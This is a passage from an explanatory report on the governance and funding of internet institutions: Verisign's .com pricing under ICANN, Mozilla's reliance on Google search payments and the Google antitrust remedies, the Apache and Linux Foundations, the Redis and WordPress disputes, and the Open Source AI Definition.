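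These rules protect the mission better than most charities' charters do, because the board can't rewrite the mission alone. They also prevent a takeover by governments, which form only one of the five groups and can't take part in the decision when the dispute concerns their own advice to the board. They protect it less well against the domain industry, because registries and registrars have a strong presence in ICANN's policymaking, while most people who pay for domain names have never heard of ICANN.

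Verisign continued to edit the root list after the handover. Domain Incite, a trade news site, reports that Verisign and its predecessors have managed the root since 1993, and that Verisign now does so under a contract with ICANN.

### Verisign and the price of .com

Verisign bought Network Solutions in 2000. It later gave up .org and sold its registrar business but kept the .com registry. The *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) requires ICANN to renew the contract when it expires, unless an arbitrator or court has found a fundamental breach and Verisign still fails to comply. Renewal therefore involves no competitive bidding for .com. The agreement also prevents ICANN's policymaking groups from limiting the price or changing the renewal terms. The Empowered Community could remove the directors who approved the contract but has no power to reject the contract itself.

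Verisign's agreements with ICANN and the Commerce Department govern its wholesale price, which the department had frozen at $7.85 a year for each name. The Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain owners, reported in 2016 that ICANN's board had extended that ceiling to 2024, although ICANN and Verisign could reopen the price if the department changed its policy. The Trump administration changed the policy in 2018. CircleID's *U.S. Government Extends Its Cooperative Agreement With Verisign* (2018) quotes the official statement that the change "repeals Obama-era price controls". Verisign still needed ICANN's consent, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a critical letter. In 2020 ICANN agreed to increases of up to 7 percent in four of every six years. Verisign took all four increases, which brought the price to $10.26 by September 2024.

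When Verisign's .com contract came up for renewal in 2024, the Registrar Stakeholder Group (2024), which represents the companies that buy from Verisign, asked ICANN to open .com to competitive bidding. ICANN refused, explaining in *Renewal of .COM Registry Agreement 2024* (2024) that the contract entitled Verisign to renewal and that Verisign had kept .com available without interruption for more than 27 years. It also said that it was not a competition authority or price regulator and that the limits on .com prices came from the Commerce Department. But in NTIA's *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024), the department said that it had no authority to set .com prices either. It believed that lower prices would serve the public and negotiated with Verisign for months. When they failed to agree, the department let the existing terms renew automatically.

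ICANN is right that its expertise is limited, but it understates its power. Its own contract set a price ceiling, which it agreed to raise. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns NTIA Decision to Preserve Corrupt Verisign ".Com" Monopoly* notes that ICANN's bylaws give it a duty to promote competition. ICANN answers that the duty applies only where competition is practicable and benefits the public. That qualification lets ICANN leave its bylaws unchanged and still do little about the monopoly that the White Paper was meant to end.

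ICANN's income from Verisign may make it cautious. Verisign pays ICANN 25 cents for each year of a .com registration, whatever the customer pays, so ICANN gains nothing directly from a higher price. In the 2024 financial year these fees came to about $38 million, or 44 percent of ICANN's income from all registries. The Registrar Stakeholder Group also pointed to another $20 million that Verisign was to pay between 2026 and 2030. ICANN could not easily replace that income. Verisign depends on ICANN too, but its contract is almost guaranteed to be renewed, so ICANN can hardly use that dependence to bargain.

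Competition developed among registrars, and Verisign may not sell .com names directly to the public. Among registries, however, new endings have not displaced .com, which had 156.7 million names in late 2024, compared with about 20 million for the next largest ending, China's .cn. Verisign (2026) reported revenue of $429 million and operating income of $294 million for the first quarter of 2026, a margin of about 68 percent. On November 1, 2026, it raised the .com price to $10.97, the largest increase its contracts allowed (Murphy, 2026, *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*). Three more such increases would bring the price to about $13.40 by 2030. Ten days later, Verisign announced launch dates for .web, a new ending that it will also run.

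## Mozilla, 1998 to 2026: funding from its main competitor

Mozilla gets most of its money from Google, a competitor whose Chrome browser has taken most of the market that Firefox once shared with Microsoft. By comparison, ICANN's largest payer is a company that ICANN oversees.

### From Netscape's code to a foundation that owns a company

By January 1998 the browser company Netscape was losing to Microsoft, which gave Internet Explorer away with Windows. That month Netscape announced that it would publish its browser's source code so outside programmers could improve it, and it did so on March 31. A group called Mozilla coordinated the work. AOL bought Netscape the next year but lost interest in the browser. In 2003 AOL cut the remaining team and pledged $2 million to help start the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that took over the project.

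The Foundation released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. People downloaded it more than 100 million times within a year, and it eventually gained 32 percent of the US desktop market, according to Mozilla's court brief (2025).

In 2005 the Foundation created the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company, to develop Firefox and sign commercial contracts. The Foundation owns all of the Corporation's stock and appoints its directors, so no investor has a vote. The Foundation's directors choose their successors, and users and volunteers have no vote. The main outside check is the California Attorney General, who supervises the Foundation as a charity.

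The Corporation keeps most of what it earns and spends it on Firefox. It also pays the Foundation royalties, largely for the use of the Foundation's trademarks. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities, and $7.8 million in donations, grants and government funding. The charity's own programs therefore depend more on the browser business than on donors.

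The Foundation's statement of purpose has become slightly stronger over time. In the 2007 manifesto, Mozilla called individuals' security on the internet fundamental. The current version adds privacy and keeps the commitment to an internet that "must remain open and accessible". Any drift from that purpose must therefore be in Mozilla's conduct.

### How a search default pays

When someone types a search into Firefox's address bar, the browser sends it to the default search engine with a code that identifies Firefox. If the person clicks an advertisement in the results, the advertiser pays the search company, which passes an agreed share to Mozilla. Users can choose another engine, but most keep the default, so search companies will pay to be the default.

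As a hypothetical example, if Firefox users made 10 billion searches a year, each search earned Google an average of 10 cents, and Mozilla's share were 40 percent, Mozilla would receive $400 million a year. If a quarter of the users left, it would receive $300 million, unless advertising prices rose or the contract guaranteed a minimum.

The price also depends on who else is bidding. Microsoft and Yahoo reportedly competed with Google for the contract in 2011, and Mozilla's royalties rose from about $162 million that year to about $305 million in 2012.

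Mozilla's audited accounts combine the Foundation and its companies. They do not separate search income from other royalties, but nearly all the royalties come from search engines. Total revenue was about $53 million in 2005, most of it from search, and grew as follows.

| Year | Total revenue ($ million) | Royalties ($ million) | Royalties as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 67 | 62 | 92% |
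| 2010 | 123 | 121 | 98% |
| 2014 | 330 | 323 | 98% |
| 2017 | 562 | 539 | 96% |
| 2018 | 451 | 430 | 95% |
| 2019 | 828 | 451 | 54% |
| 2020 | 497 | 441 | 89% |
| 2021 | 600 | 528 | 88% |
| 2022 | 593 | 510 | 86% |
| 2023 | 653 | 495 | 76% |

Royalties made up a low share of revenue in 2019 because of a single payment of about $338 million that settled a dispute with Yahoo. The fall in their share in 2023 came mostly from investment returns, not from progress toward independence. The Mozilla Foundation reported that subscription and advertising revenue, its main alternative to search, fell from $75.7 million in 2022 to $64.8 million in 2023. Excluding investment income and donations, royalties made up about 87 percent of revenue in 2022 and 88 percent in 2023.

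Firefox lost users while this income grew. It had about 31 percent of browser use worldwide in 2010, around a fifth of desktop use in 2014, and less than a tenth by 2020. Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral* puts its recent share of all browser use at 2.5 to 6 percent, depending on the method. In its 2025 brief, Mozilla counted 27 million monthly users in the United States and more than 200 million worldwide. Rising advertising prices and competition among bidders made up for the lost users, so Mozilla could not easily tell from its income that its influence was shrinking.

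Mozilla saved much of the money. Its net assets grew from $255 million at the end of 2013 (Mozilla Foundation, *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014*) to $1.34 billion at the end of 2023, or about two and a half years of spending at the 2023 rate. Pfeffer and Salancik described building reserves as one protection against resource dependence, and Mozilla's reserves give it time to respond if Google stops paying.

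### Copy protection and the Yahoo contract

In May 2014 Mozilla announced that Firefox would support copy-protected video, three years before the W3C approved the standard for it. Chrome, Safari and Internet Explorer were already adding support. Mozilla said it disliked the technology, but people who could not watch films in Firefox would use another browser. The Free Software Foundation condemned the decision because it put a closed module into a free browser.

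Mozilla limited the damage by running the module in a sandbox, which restricts its access to the rest of the computer. It also let users turn the module off and offered a version of Firefox without it. The decision was still a lasting departure from the principle that users should be able to inspect and change the software on their computers. Mozilla made it to keep its users, and might have been able to refuse the module if Firefox had had a larger market share. There is no sign that Google asked for the change.

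Later that year Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States. Yahoo reportedly guaranteed $375 million a year, and some critics saw the contract as a sale of users to the highest bidder. Mozilla said it wanted more competition in search. The contract also reduced Mozilla's dependence on Google, so it is weak evidence that Mozilla drifted from its mission.

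Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, later testified that users complained about the change almost immediately, switched to other search engines, and in some cases eventually left Firefox. Mozilla ended the contract in 2017, after Verizon had bought Yahoo, and returned to Google. Mozilla told the court in its 2025 brief that search traffic and revenue then increased again. Annual royalties nevertheless fell from $539 million in 2017 to about $430 million in 2018, probably because Yahoo had guaranteed more than its searches earned.

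Another company could therefore match Google's money for a few years, but only by paying more than the searches were worth to it.

### Layoffs, advertising and new terms

Mozilla laid off about 70 people in January 2020 and about 250 more in August, roughly a quarter of its staff at the time. Its chief executive, Mitchell Baker, said the pandemic had reduced revenue and Mozilla needed products that earned money without search. The August cuts ended Mozilla's work on Servo, an experimental browser engine, which the Linux Foundation took over. They also removed much of the team that wrote Mozilla's widely used documentation for web developers.

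Critics contrasted the layoffs with Baker's pay, which rose from about $2.5 million in 2018 to about $6.9 million in 2022. Mozilla could have afforded to keep more people for a while, since the Mozilla Foundation reported net assets of $843 million at the end of 2020. But it would need those reserves if it lost Google's payments. The layoffs reduced what Mozilla could do for its mission but didn't change the mission, and Mozilla kept the engine that Firefox uses.

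In June 2024 Mozilla bought Anonym, a company founded by two former Meta executives. Anonym measures whether advertisements lead to sales. It combines data from advertisers and websites in a protected system and returns only totals. Mozilla argued that advertising pays for much of the free web, so a browser maker that cares about privacy should help replace individual tracking with something better.

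The next month Firefox switched on a test of a related measurement feature without asking users first. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint. Mozilla said the test was small and protected users' identities, but that it should have explained the feature better. The purchase might eventually reduce Mozilla's dependence on a single payer. It also gives Mozilla a reason to want advertising to succeed, which could make Mozilla more cautious about blocking ads.

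In November 2024 the Foundation cut about 30 percent of its staff and closed its advocacy division. It said it would spread advocacy across its other work. This decision received less attention than the changes to Firefox, although campaigning for an open internet is closer to the Foundation's stated purpose than selling subscriptions.

Mozilla published Firefox's first terms of use in February 2025. The terms gave Mozilla a worldwide license to use the information people entered through Firefox, to help them use the web. Many users feared that Mozilla wanted to own what they typed or use it to train AI. Within days, Mozilla rewrote the clause and said it claimed no ownership of that information. The clause was a mistake rather than drift, judged by whether the change lasted.

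At the same time, Mozilla removed its longstanding promise that it never sold users' personal data and never would, and it did not fully restore it. Mozilla explained that some laws define a sale broadly and that it shares some data with advertising partners, usually after removing identifying details or combining many people's data. The explanation is plausible, since California's definition covers exchanges that involve no cash. But Mozilla replaced a simple promise with a qualified one while its advertising business was growing. This is the clearest case of drift among its disputed decisions, although its manifesto remained unchanged.

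### AI in the browser

Mozilla's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, said in December 2025 that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". Many users objected, partly because they had chosen Firefox to avoid AI features. Mozilla promised that AI would remain optional, and in February 2026 it added a setting that turns off all of Firefox's generative AI features.

One of the features is Smart Window, a separate browsing mode with an AI assistant. It was still in beta in August 2026 (Mendes, *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more*).

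Mozilla presents its AI work as a continuation of its mission. If people reach the web through assistants, the companies that control the assistants could gain the power Microsoft once had over browsers. Mozilla has put $30 million into Mozilla.ai, a company set up to build trustworthy AI, and developed Llamafile, software that runs language models on a user's computer. In early 2026, the Foundation said it would use its reserves to support other organizations building open alternatives to the largest AI companies.

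Mozilla describes its companies as having a "double bottom line", meaning they should serve the Foundation's purpose and also make money. An AI assistant that users can decline to use fits that description. Mozilla would drift from its purpose if it let Firefox deteriorate to pay for the assistant, or made the browser depend on one AI supplier as it now depends on one search engine.

### Privacy features and an independent engine

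Even while taking Google's money, Mozilla made choices that hurt advertising companies, including Google. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many known trackers by default, including some that Google's advertising business uses. It later added Total Cookie Protection, which stores cookies separately for each website, so a tracker on both a shoe shop and a news site can no longer use the same cookie to connect the two visits. Apple publicly thanked Mozilla for inspiring its own anti-tracking policy. Mozilla also helped found the organization behind Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free encryption certificates.

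Mozilla's largest expense in keeping the web open is Gecko, Firefox's browser engine. An engine turns a web page's code into what people see and use. Only two other major engines remain, Apple's WebKit and Google's Blink. Microsoft gave up its own engine and built its Edge browser on Google's code.

If Gecko disappeared, Apple and Google would have more control over which web standards succeed, and developers would have less reason to test their sites in any other browser engine. Gecko is open source, so other programmers could fork it. Projects such as Tor Browser already build on it, but they rely on Mozilla's engineers to keep it secure and compatible.

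Other small browsers are a poor guide to what Mozilla could do without Google's money. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, argued that Mozilla should never have relied on that money and pointed to Vivaldi and Brave, which found other income. But both browsers use Google's engine, so they avoid much of the cost that Mozilla has to cover.

### The Google search case

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over payments that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Fortune (2024) called Mozilla potentially the biggest loser from the ruling. It said some people might blame Mozilla for not using Google's money to make Firefox more distinctive. It also said Mozilla might be able to sign a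 contract with Microsoft's Bing.

To restore competition, the government asked the judge to bar Google for ten years from paying for distribution. Mozilla opposed the ban. Muhlheim testified in May 2025 that Firefox produced about 90 percent of the Corporation's revenue and that the ban would be an "existential threat". In its brief that month, Mozilla said it would lose about 85 percent of its US revenue. Mehta had written in an order that January that Firefox depended on Google's payments "for its very survival".

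The government answered that Mozilla could sell the default search placement to someone else. Mozilla had spent five months studying a switch to Bing and concluded that its revenue would fall sharply, even if Microsoft did not pay less once Google could no longer bid. The public version of the brief redacts the projected loss, so outsiders cannot check it there. Mozilla told the court that the government had never challenged the study's results or methods.

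In September 2025 Mehta rejected the ban. He prohibited exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but Google may still pay for defaults. It may no longer make those payments conditional on remaining the default for more than a year. Mehta reasoned that ending the payments would almost certainly cause substantial, and in some cases crippling, harm to distributors and their customers. Mozilla welcomed the decision in *Defending an open web* and noted that the judge had cited its testimony.

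Google appealed the finding that it broke the law, and the government appealed the court's refusal to ban payments. Mozilla filed another brief in August 2026, warning that a ban could force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026). Mozilla took no position on the rest of the case. In October, the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

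Mehta's decision let Mozilla keep its main source of money, Google, but made that money less certain over the long term. Mozilla's contract with Google was due to expire in 2026. The one-year limit lets Mozilla seek better offers more often, but prevents it from securing a longer commitment from Google. Mozilla has also added smaller partners. Rijo (2026), in *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*, reported that Firefox had made Startpage, a privacy-focused search engine, a built-in option in those countries, and that Exa now supplied web results for Firefox's AI answers. Google remains the default search engine.

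### Search competition against browser competition

The government argues for banning the payments because Google earns more from each search than its rivals do and can therefore outbid them for defaults. The extra searches then help Google improve its results and earn still more. Tara Pincock, who wrote a brief for the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* campaign, argues that Google bought its dominance with these payments and will keep that dominance if the payments continue.

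The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) that Mehta should have considered whether a remedy would be effective before considering its harm to others. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont. A lower court had refused to make du Pont sell illegally acquired stock because a sale would hurt innocent stockholders. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that a remedy must first be effective and that a court may consider harm to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. On this view, Mozilla is like the stockholders, and Mehta had no power to sacrifice competition in search to protect competition in browsers.

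Mozilla's best reply is that it is small. Its 2025 brief cited the government's calculation that Google's contracts with independent browser makers covered only 2.3 percent of Google's US search traffic. The government's economist estimated that extending the ban to those companies would move just 0.6 percent of Google's market share to competitors. If these figures are roughly right, exempting Firefox would do very little harm to search competition and would help keep a third browser engine alive.

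Mehta's decision went much further than such an exemption, because it also allowed payments to Apple and Samsung, which control far more searches. The harm to Mozilla is therefore a good reason to exempt Mozilla but a weak reason to reject the whole ban. The government left some room for an exemption by accepting in its brief that, if a partial ban and a complete ban would both restore competition, the court could choose the one that did less harm to others.

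The Knight-Georgetown Institute has proposed another compromise, which it calls Pay for Half. Google could pay to be the default on no more than half of the devices in each of a partner's product lines. Competing search engines could bid for the rest, and the partner would keep some of Google's money. The plan suits phone makers better than Mozilla, which would have to set a default that its users like less, as it did with Yahoo, though only for half of them.

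Mozilla's arguments may be sound, but it is awkward for an organization founded to prevent one company's control to ask a court to let a monopolist keep paying it. Google also uses Mozilla's choice in its own defense. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google told the appeals court that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most money. The government replies that distributors made that choice while Google was making it harder for competitors to improve. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, so it had its own reasons to defend the payments and Google did not need to tell it what to say.

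Mozilla depends on Google partly because Google has a monopoly on search. If there were several strong search companies, Mozilla could replace Google as easily as any other customer, and the competing bids of 2011 suggest that it would earn more. A ban on Google's payments might eventually create those competitors. But Mehta expected even the data-sharing measures to take years to affect competition, and Mozilla's reserves would cover only a few years of its current spending. An exemption from the ban would let Mozilla survive until competitors emerged, if Google still wanted to pay.

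## Open-source foundations funded by companies, 1999 to 2026

Mozilla relies on one company that it cannot easily replace. The Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation take money from many companies, including direct competitors, but the two foundations give these funders very different rights. Volunteers who maintained the Apache web server founded the Apache Software Foundation in 1999. Two industry groups merged to form the Linux Foundation in 2007. The figures below come mainly from the Apache Software Foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) and the Linux Foundation's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) and *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

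| | Apache Software Foundation | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Trade association, 501(c)(6) |
| Voting members | 1,188 individuals | Companies, in three classes |
| Board | Nine directors elected by the members | Up to 20 Platinum directors, three Gold, one Silver and up to five at-large |
| Highest standard fee | $125,000 a year | $500,000 a year |
| What the fee buys | Publicity | A board seat, if one is free |
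| Annual revenue | $3.9 million (financial year 2026) | $311 million (2025 forecast) |

### Sponsors without votes at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation's members elect new members from among programmers who have proved themselves in its projects. Companies cannot become members. A company that sponsors the foundation gets a logo and link on a thank-you page and, at the highest level, a joint press release, according to the foundation's donation site. The foundation's *Our Sponsors* page lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft at that level. Brian Behlendorf, one of the founders, argued in Datamation's *Apache Celebrates Ten Years* that accepting any company as a sponsor reassures people that no company can take Apache over.

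Sponsors paid Apache $1.9 million in the 2026 financial year. A top sponsor's standard fee is less than 7 percent of that, so Apache could absorb the loss of any one sponsor. Sponsorship fell from 88 percent of revenue in 2025 to 49 percent in 2026 because public donations rose from $112,000 to $1.75 million, an increase that may not recur.

In April 2026 Apache also started a $10 million campaign for AI work (Scientific Computing World, *The Apache Software Foundation launches $10M responsible AI initiative*, 2026). The campaign seeks targeted sponsorship, which pays for a particular purpose. Its goal is more than two and a half times Apache's annual revenue, so even without a vote, these sponsors could affect which work Apache can afford.

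Companies have some influence over the Apache Software Foundation's projects because they employ many of the programmers, although the foundation's *ASF Sponsorship 2026* (2026) promises that the projects have "no corporate influence". In 2016, Apache's board objected to the influence of DataStax, which sold a commercial version of the Apache database Cassandra and employed many of Cassandra's developers. A DataStax founder stepped down as the project's chair, and the company moved much of its effort to its own version. Apache kept control of Cassandra but lost some of the labor DataStax had been paying for.

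### Seats for companies at the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation's purpose is to support, promote, protect and standardize Linux and other open-source software. Its bylaws contain no promise to prevent concentrated power. Each Platinum member with a board seat appoints one of its own employees, officers or directors and can replace that person at any time. The companies' directors must always outnumber the at-large directors, whom the board chooses. Nonprofits and governments may join only as nonvoting members.

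One rule limits each corporate group to two people on the board, however much it pays. In 2025 the directors included employees of Google, Huawei, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

Platinum members' power over the Linux Foundation comes mainly from its bylaws rather than from their membership fees. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation project, gives the annual fees as $500,000 for Platinum and $100,000 for Gold. At that price, 20 Platinum members would pay $10 million, about 3 percent of the foundation's revenue. The foundation could therefore survive the loss of any one of them, although the same companies also pay for events, training and individual projects.

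The foundation expected to spend $8.4 million on the Linux kernel in 2025, about 3 percent of its total spending. Lunduke, in *Linux Foundation Drops Linux Spending to Historic Lows in 2024*, calculated that the kernel's share of revenue fell from 3.4 percent in 2021 to 2.3 percent in 2024. In the 2025 forecast, that share was 2.7 percent. These figures show how far the foundation has expanded beyond Linux, but they are a poor measure of support for the kernel because companies employ most kernel developers. About $182 million went to supporting other projects, including Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers.

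Until January 2016, individuals who paid the Linux Foundation $99 a year could elect two of its directors, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*. The foundation then removed that right from its bylaws. It made no official announcement, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership*. Companies already had a large majority on the board. Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation No Longer Allows Community Representation* counted ten Platinum directors, three Gold and one Silver.

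Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who publicized the change, pointed out that Karen Sandler had recently announced she would run for one of the seats. Sandler led the Software Freedom Conservancy, which was funding a GPL lawsuit against VMware, a member of the foundation. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, answered that the community directors had kept their seats and that only the way of recruiting them had changed.

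The timing makes Garrett's suspicion reasonable but does not prove a motive. The change did remove individuals' only way to seat a director whom the companies disliked. ICANN had made a similar change in 2002. A trade association can admit individuals as members. The bylaws of the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports software for running data centers, made them a class of members alongside its Gold and Platinum companies.

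### Capture and neutral ground

The Linux Foundation's design is open to criticism even if no single company controls it, because large technology companies share interests that users may not have. They want free components and few lawsuits over licenses, and a board on which they hold most of the seats can favor these interests even while its members compete fiercely. Companies also expect their seats to give them influence. When Google renewed its Platinum membership, its new director told the Linux Foundation that the renewal meant "a more active leadership role in the projects that define our industry".

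Defenders reply that companies will build on a competitor's technology only if the competitor cannot later take it back. Google gave Kubernetes to a Linux Foundation body in 2015, and Amazon and Microsoft now sell services based on it. Google initially kept control of a related program, Istio. IBM, which had helped develop Istio, complained publicly in 2020, and Google gave the program to the same body in 2022. In addition, each project's maintainers, rather than the foundation's board, decide what goes into Linux or Kubernetes.

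The defenders are right about control by one firm. But their reply does little to address the worry about an industry acting together, because the companies with seats benefit when it does.

Researchers have studied companies' contributions more closely than companies' influence on boards. *Inflow and Retention in OSS Communities with Commercial Involvement* (Minghui Zhou and colleagues, 2016) compared three competing Java servers, Geronimo, JBoss and JOnAS. Fewer outsiders joined when a company had full control and was heavily involved, although contributors stayed longer. Where control was shared, more outsiders joined even as companies became more involved. Three projects are too few to separate the effect of control from other differences between them.

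*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (Yuxia Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenStack, a large collection of cloud programs under a neutral foundation. It found that more than 73 percent of OpenStack's code repositories had each been dominated by a single company, and that dominated projects were less likely to survive. The study cannot establish that dominance caused projects to fail, since a company may be the last contributor left in a project that is already failing. But it shows that a neutral foundation can have many members while individual parts of its software depend on a single company.

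### Three programs without a neutral owner

Three widely used programs belonged to companies rather than foundations. Elasticsearch searches large collections of data, Terraform sets up cloud servers from written instructions, and Redis keeps data in memory so websites can retrieve it quickly. The companies complained that cloud providers, especially Amazon, earned money from the software without paying enough toward its development. Each company changed its program's license to restrict competing services.

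| Program | License change | Fork | Home of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | January 2021 | OpenSearch | Amazon, then a Linux Foundation body from September 2024 |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu | Linux Foundation |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey | Linux Foundation |

The owners could do this because the old licenses were permissive enough or contributors had signed agreements giving the company broad rights. Users could still fork the last open version.

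The owners presented themselves, with some justification, as small companies resisting Amazon, which is far larger than any of them. But the new licenses gave each owner more control over everyone else. OpenSearch did not disperse control immediately either, because Amazon owned it for more than three years.

### From Redis to Valkey

The company behind Redis promised in 2018 that the program's core would always be under its permissive license. It broke that promise on March 20, 2024. By then outsiders were writing much of the code. LWN, a Linux news site, counted the changes made since version 7.0 in 2022 and found that one engineer at the Chinese company Tencent had written nearly a quarter of them, while employees of the company behind Redis had written about a fifth.

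Eight days later, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, which started from Redis 7.2.4 and had support from Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. Its technical committee had one member each from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent, several of whom had maintained Redis. The project published its first stable release in April and a major new version, 8.0, in September.

In October 2024, Amazon began offering Valkey for 20 to 33 percent less than its Redis service. Red Hat replaced Redis with Valkey in RHEL 10. In a 2024 survey by Percona, about three-quarters of Redis users said they were using, testing or considering Valkey because of the license change. Percona sells support for Valkey, and its figure includes users who were only considering it.

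Dawn Foster of CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that measures open-source communities, compared contributions to Redis, Elasticsearch and Terraform before and after their license changes. Regular outside contributors left Redis, and many moved to its fork, Valkey. Contributions to Elasticsearch and Terraform changed less because their owners' employees had already written most of the code.

In May 2025 the company offered Redis under the AGPL as well, which made new versions open source again. It acknowledged that the 2024 change had damaged its relationship with the community. Elastic had added the AGPL as a licence option for its Elasticsearch software in August 2024.

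Users could leave Redis quickly because some of the world's largest companies wanted to leave too and already employed people who knew the code. Users of a program that mainly serves small businesses might not get such help. The fork also did not reduce the cloud companies' power. They gained a shared program that no competitor could make proprietary, and customers still pay to use it on the cloud companies' servers.

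### WordPress and the control of a name

Copying the code does not settle every question of control. *What does an open source license decide, and what doesn't it?* (Robertson, 2026) compares 15 projects and identifies questions a license leaves open, including who controls the name, who has access, who holds each role and who hears appeals. All of these mattered in a dispute over WordPress, the free program used by more than 40 percent of websites.

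Matt Mullenweg co-created WordPress and founded Automattic, which sells WordPress services. In 2010 Automattic gave the WordPress trademark to a new charity, the WordPress Foundation. The charity immediately gave Automattic an exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable license to use the name commercially. Mullenweg ran Automattic and sat on the charity's three-person board. He also personally owned WordPress.org, the site that distributes WordPress updates and add-ons.

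In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly called WP Engine, a competing host, a "cancer" for profiting from WordPress without giving much back. In its reply, WP Engine alleged that Automattic had threatened to "go to war" unless WP Engine paid it tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Tsai, 2024, *Automattic vs. WP Engine*). In a written proposal, Automattic asked for 8 percent of WP Engine's revenue, in money or employees' time, and said WP Engine was misusing the WordPress trademark.

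Mullenweg then blocked WP Engine from WordPress.org and took over the listing of one of WP Engine's popular add-ons. WP Engine sued in October, and in December a federal judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, ordered the defendants to restore its access. TechRadar's *Court orders WordPress parent company to stop blocking WP Engine access* reports that WP Engine's average daily cancellation requests had risen 14 percent in late September.

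In its *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on which of WP Engine's claims could proceed. The judge dismissed the attempted extortion claim for good and also dismissed two monopoly claims, according to PPC Land's *WordPress founders beat major lawsuit claims in federal court ruling*. Courthouse News reported that WP Engine had 21 days to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *WordPress Must Face Defamation, Fraud Claims in Trademark Suit* (2025) reported that the defamation and fraud claims survived. Automattic filed trademark counterclaims in October 2025.

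Automattic's board reportedly forced Mullenweg to take leave in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg 'forced' into leave of absence*). Montti reported that he was back in charge within days (2026, *Matt Mullenweg Apparently Back In Charge At Automattic*). Later that month, the judge let WP Engine's antitrust claims proceed but agreed with Automattic on seven other points (Montti, 2026, *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*).

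WP Engine also asked the court to sanction Automattic over deleted messages. In April a magistrate judge found its concerns plausible, according to Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*. By October a judge was leaning against sanctions because he had not seen enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence, according to *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026). That month ICANN's list of applications for new domain endings showed that Automattic had applied for .wordpress, *Automattic Wants .wordpress. It Doesn't Own WordPress* (2026) reports.

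The courts have not decided who is right about the trademark or the payment demand, but the weakness in WordPress's governance is clear either way. The charity owned the name but had given away the commercial rights it could have used to check Automattic, and the same person had a leading role on both sides of that agreement. WP Engine could copy WordPress freely, but its customers still needed updates from a site controlled by a competitor's chief executive. In June 2025 the Linux Foundation launched FAIR, a project to distribute WordPress add-ons through many independent servers.

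### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative is the charity that maintains the Open Source Definition, its standard for what software counts as open source. The definition covers code, but an AI model also contains weights, the numbers it learns from training data. Someone with only the weights can adapt the model but cannot fully examine or repeat its training.

The Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the code used to train and run the system, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the system. A developer that cannot legally share the training data may instead describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

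Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, a hospital can release a model trained on patients' scans as open source even if privacy law prevents it from publishing the scans, as long as it explains how it selected and processed them. Supporters argued that a stricter rule would exclude such models and that almost no useful AI would qualify. Opponents, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that users cannot study or rebuild a system from a description of its data, and that the Initiative should have admitted that few models were open.

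The dispute also concerned the Initiative's funding. Its sponsors included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which develop AI and have reasons to keep their training data private. A grant from the Sloan Foundation, a private charity, helped pay for the drafting. The sponsors did not get everything they wanted. Meta's Llama models, whose use Meta restricts, failed the definition, and Meta publicly disagreed with it. But the exception for data helped companies, and critics could not tell whether the Initiative had been persuaded of its merits or wanted to avoid offending its funders.

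The Initiative handled the opposition badly. In its 2025 board election, Bradley Kühn and the open-source lawyer Richard Fontana campaigned to repeal the definition. They objected to parts of an agreement that the Initiative required directors to sign, including a duty to support the board's decisions publicly. The Initiative disqualified them after voting ended and did not publish their vote totals. Members' votes were only advisory, because the sitting board formally appoints the directors.

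### Agent protocols from December 2025

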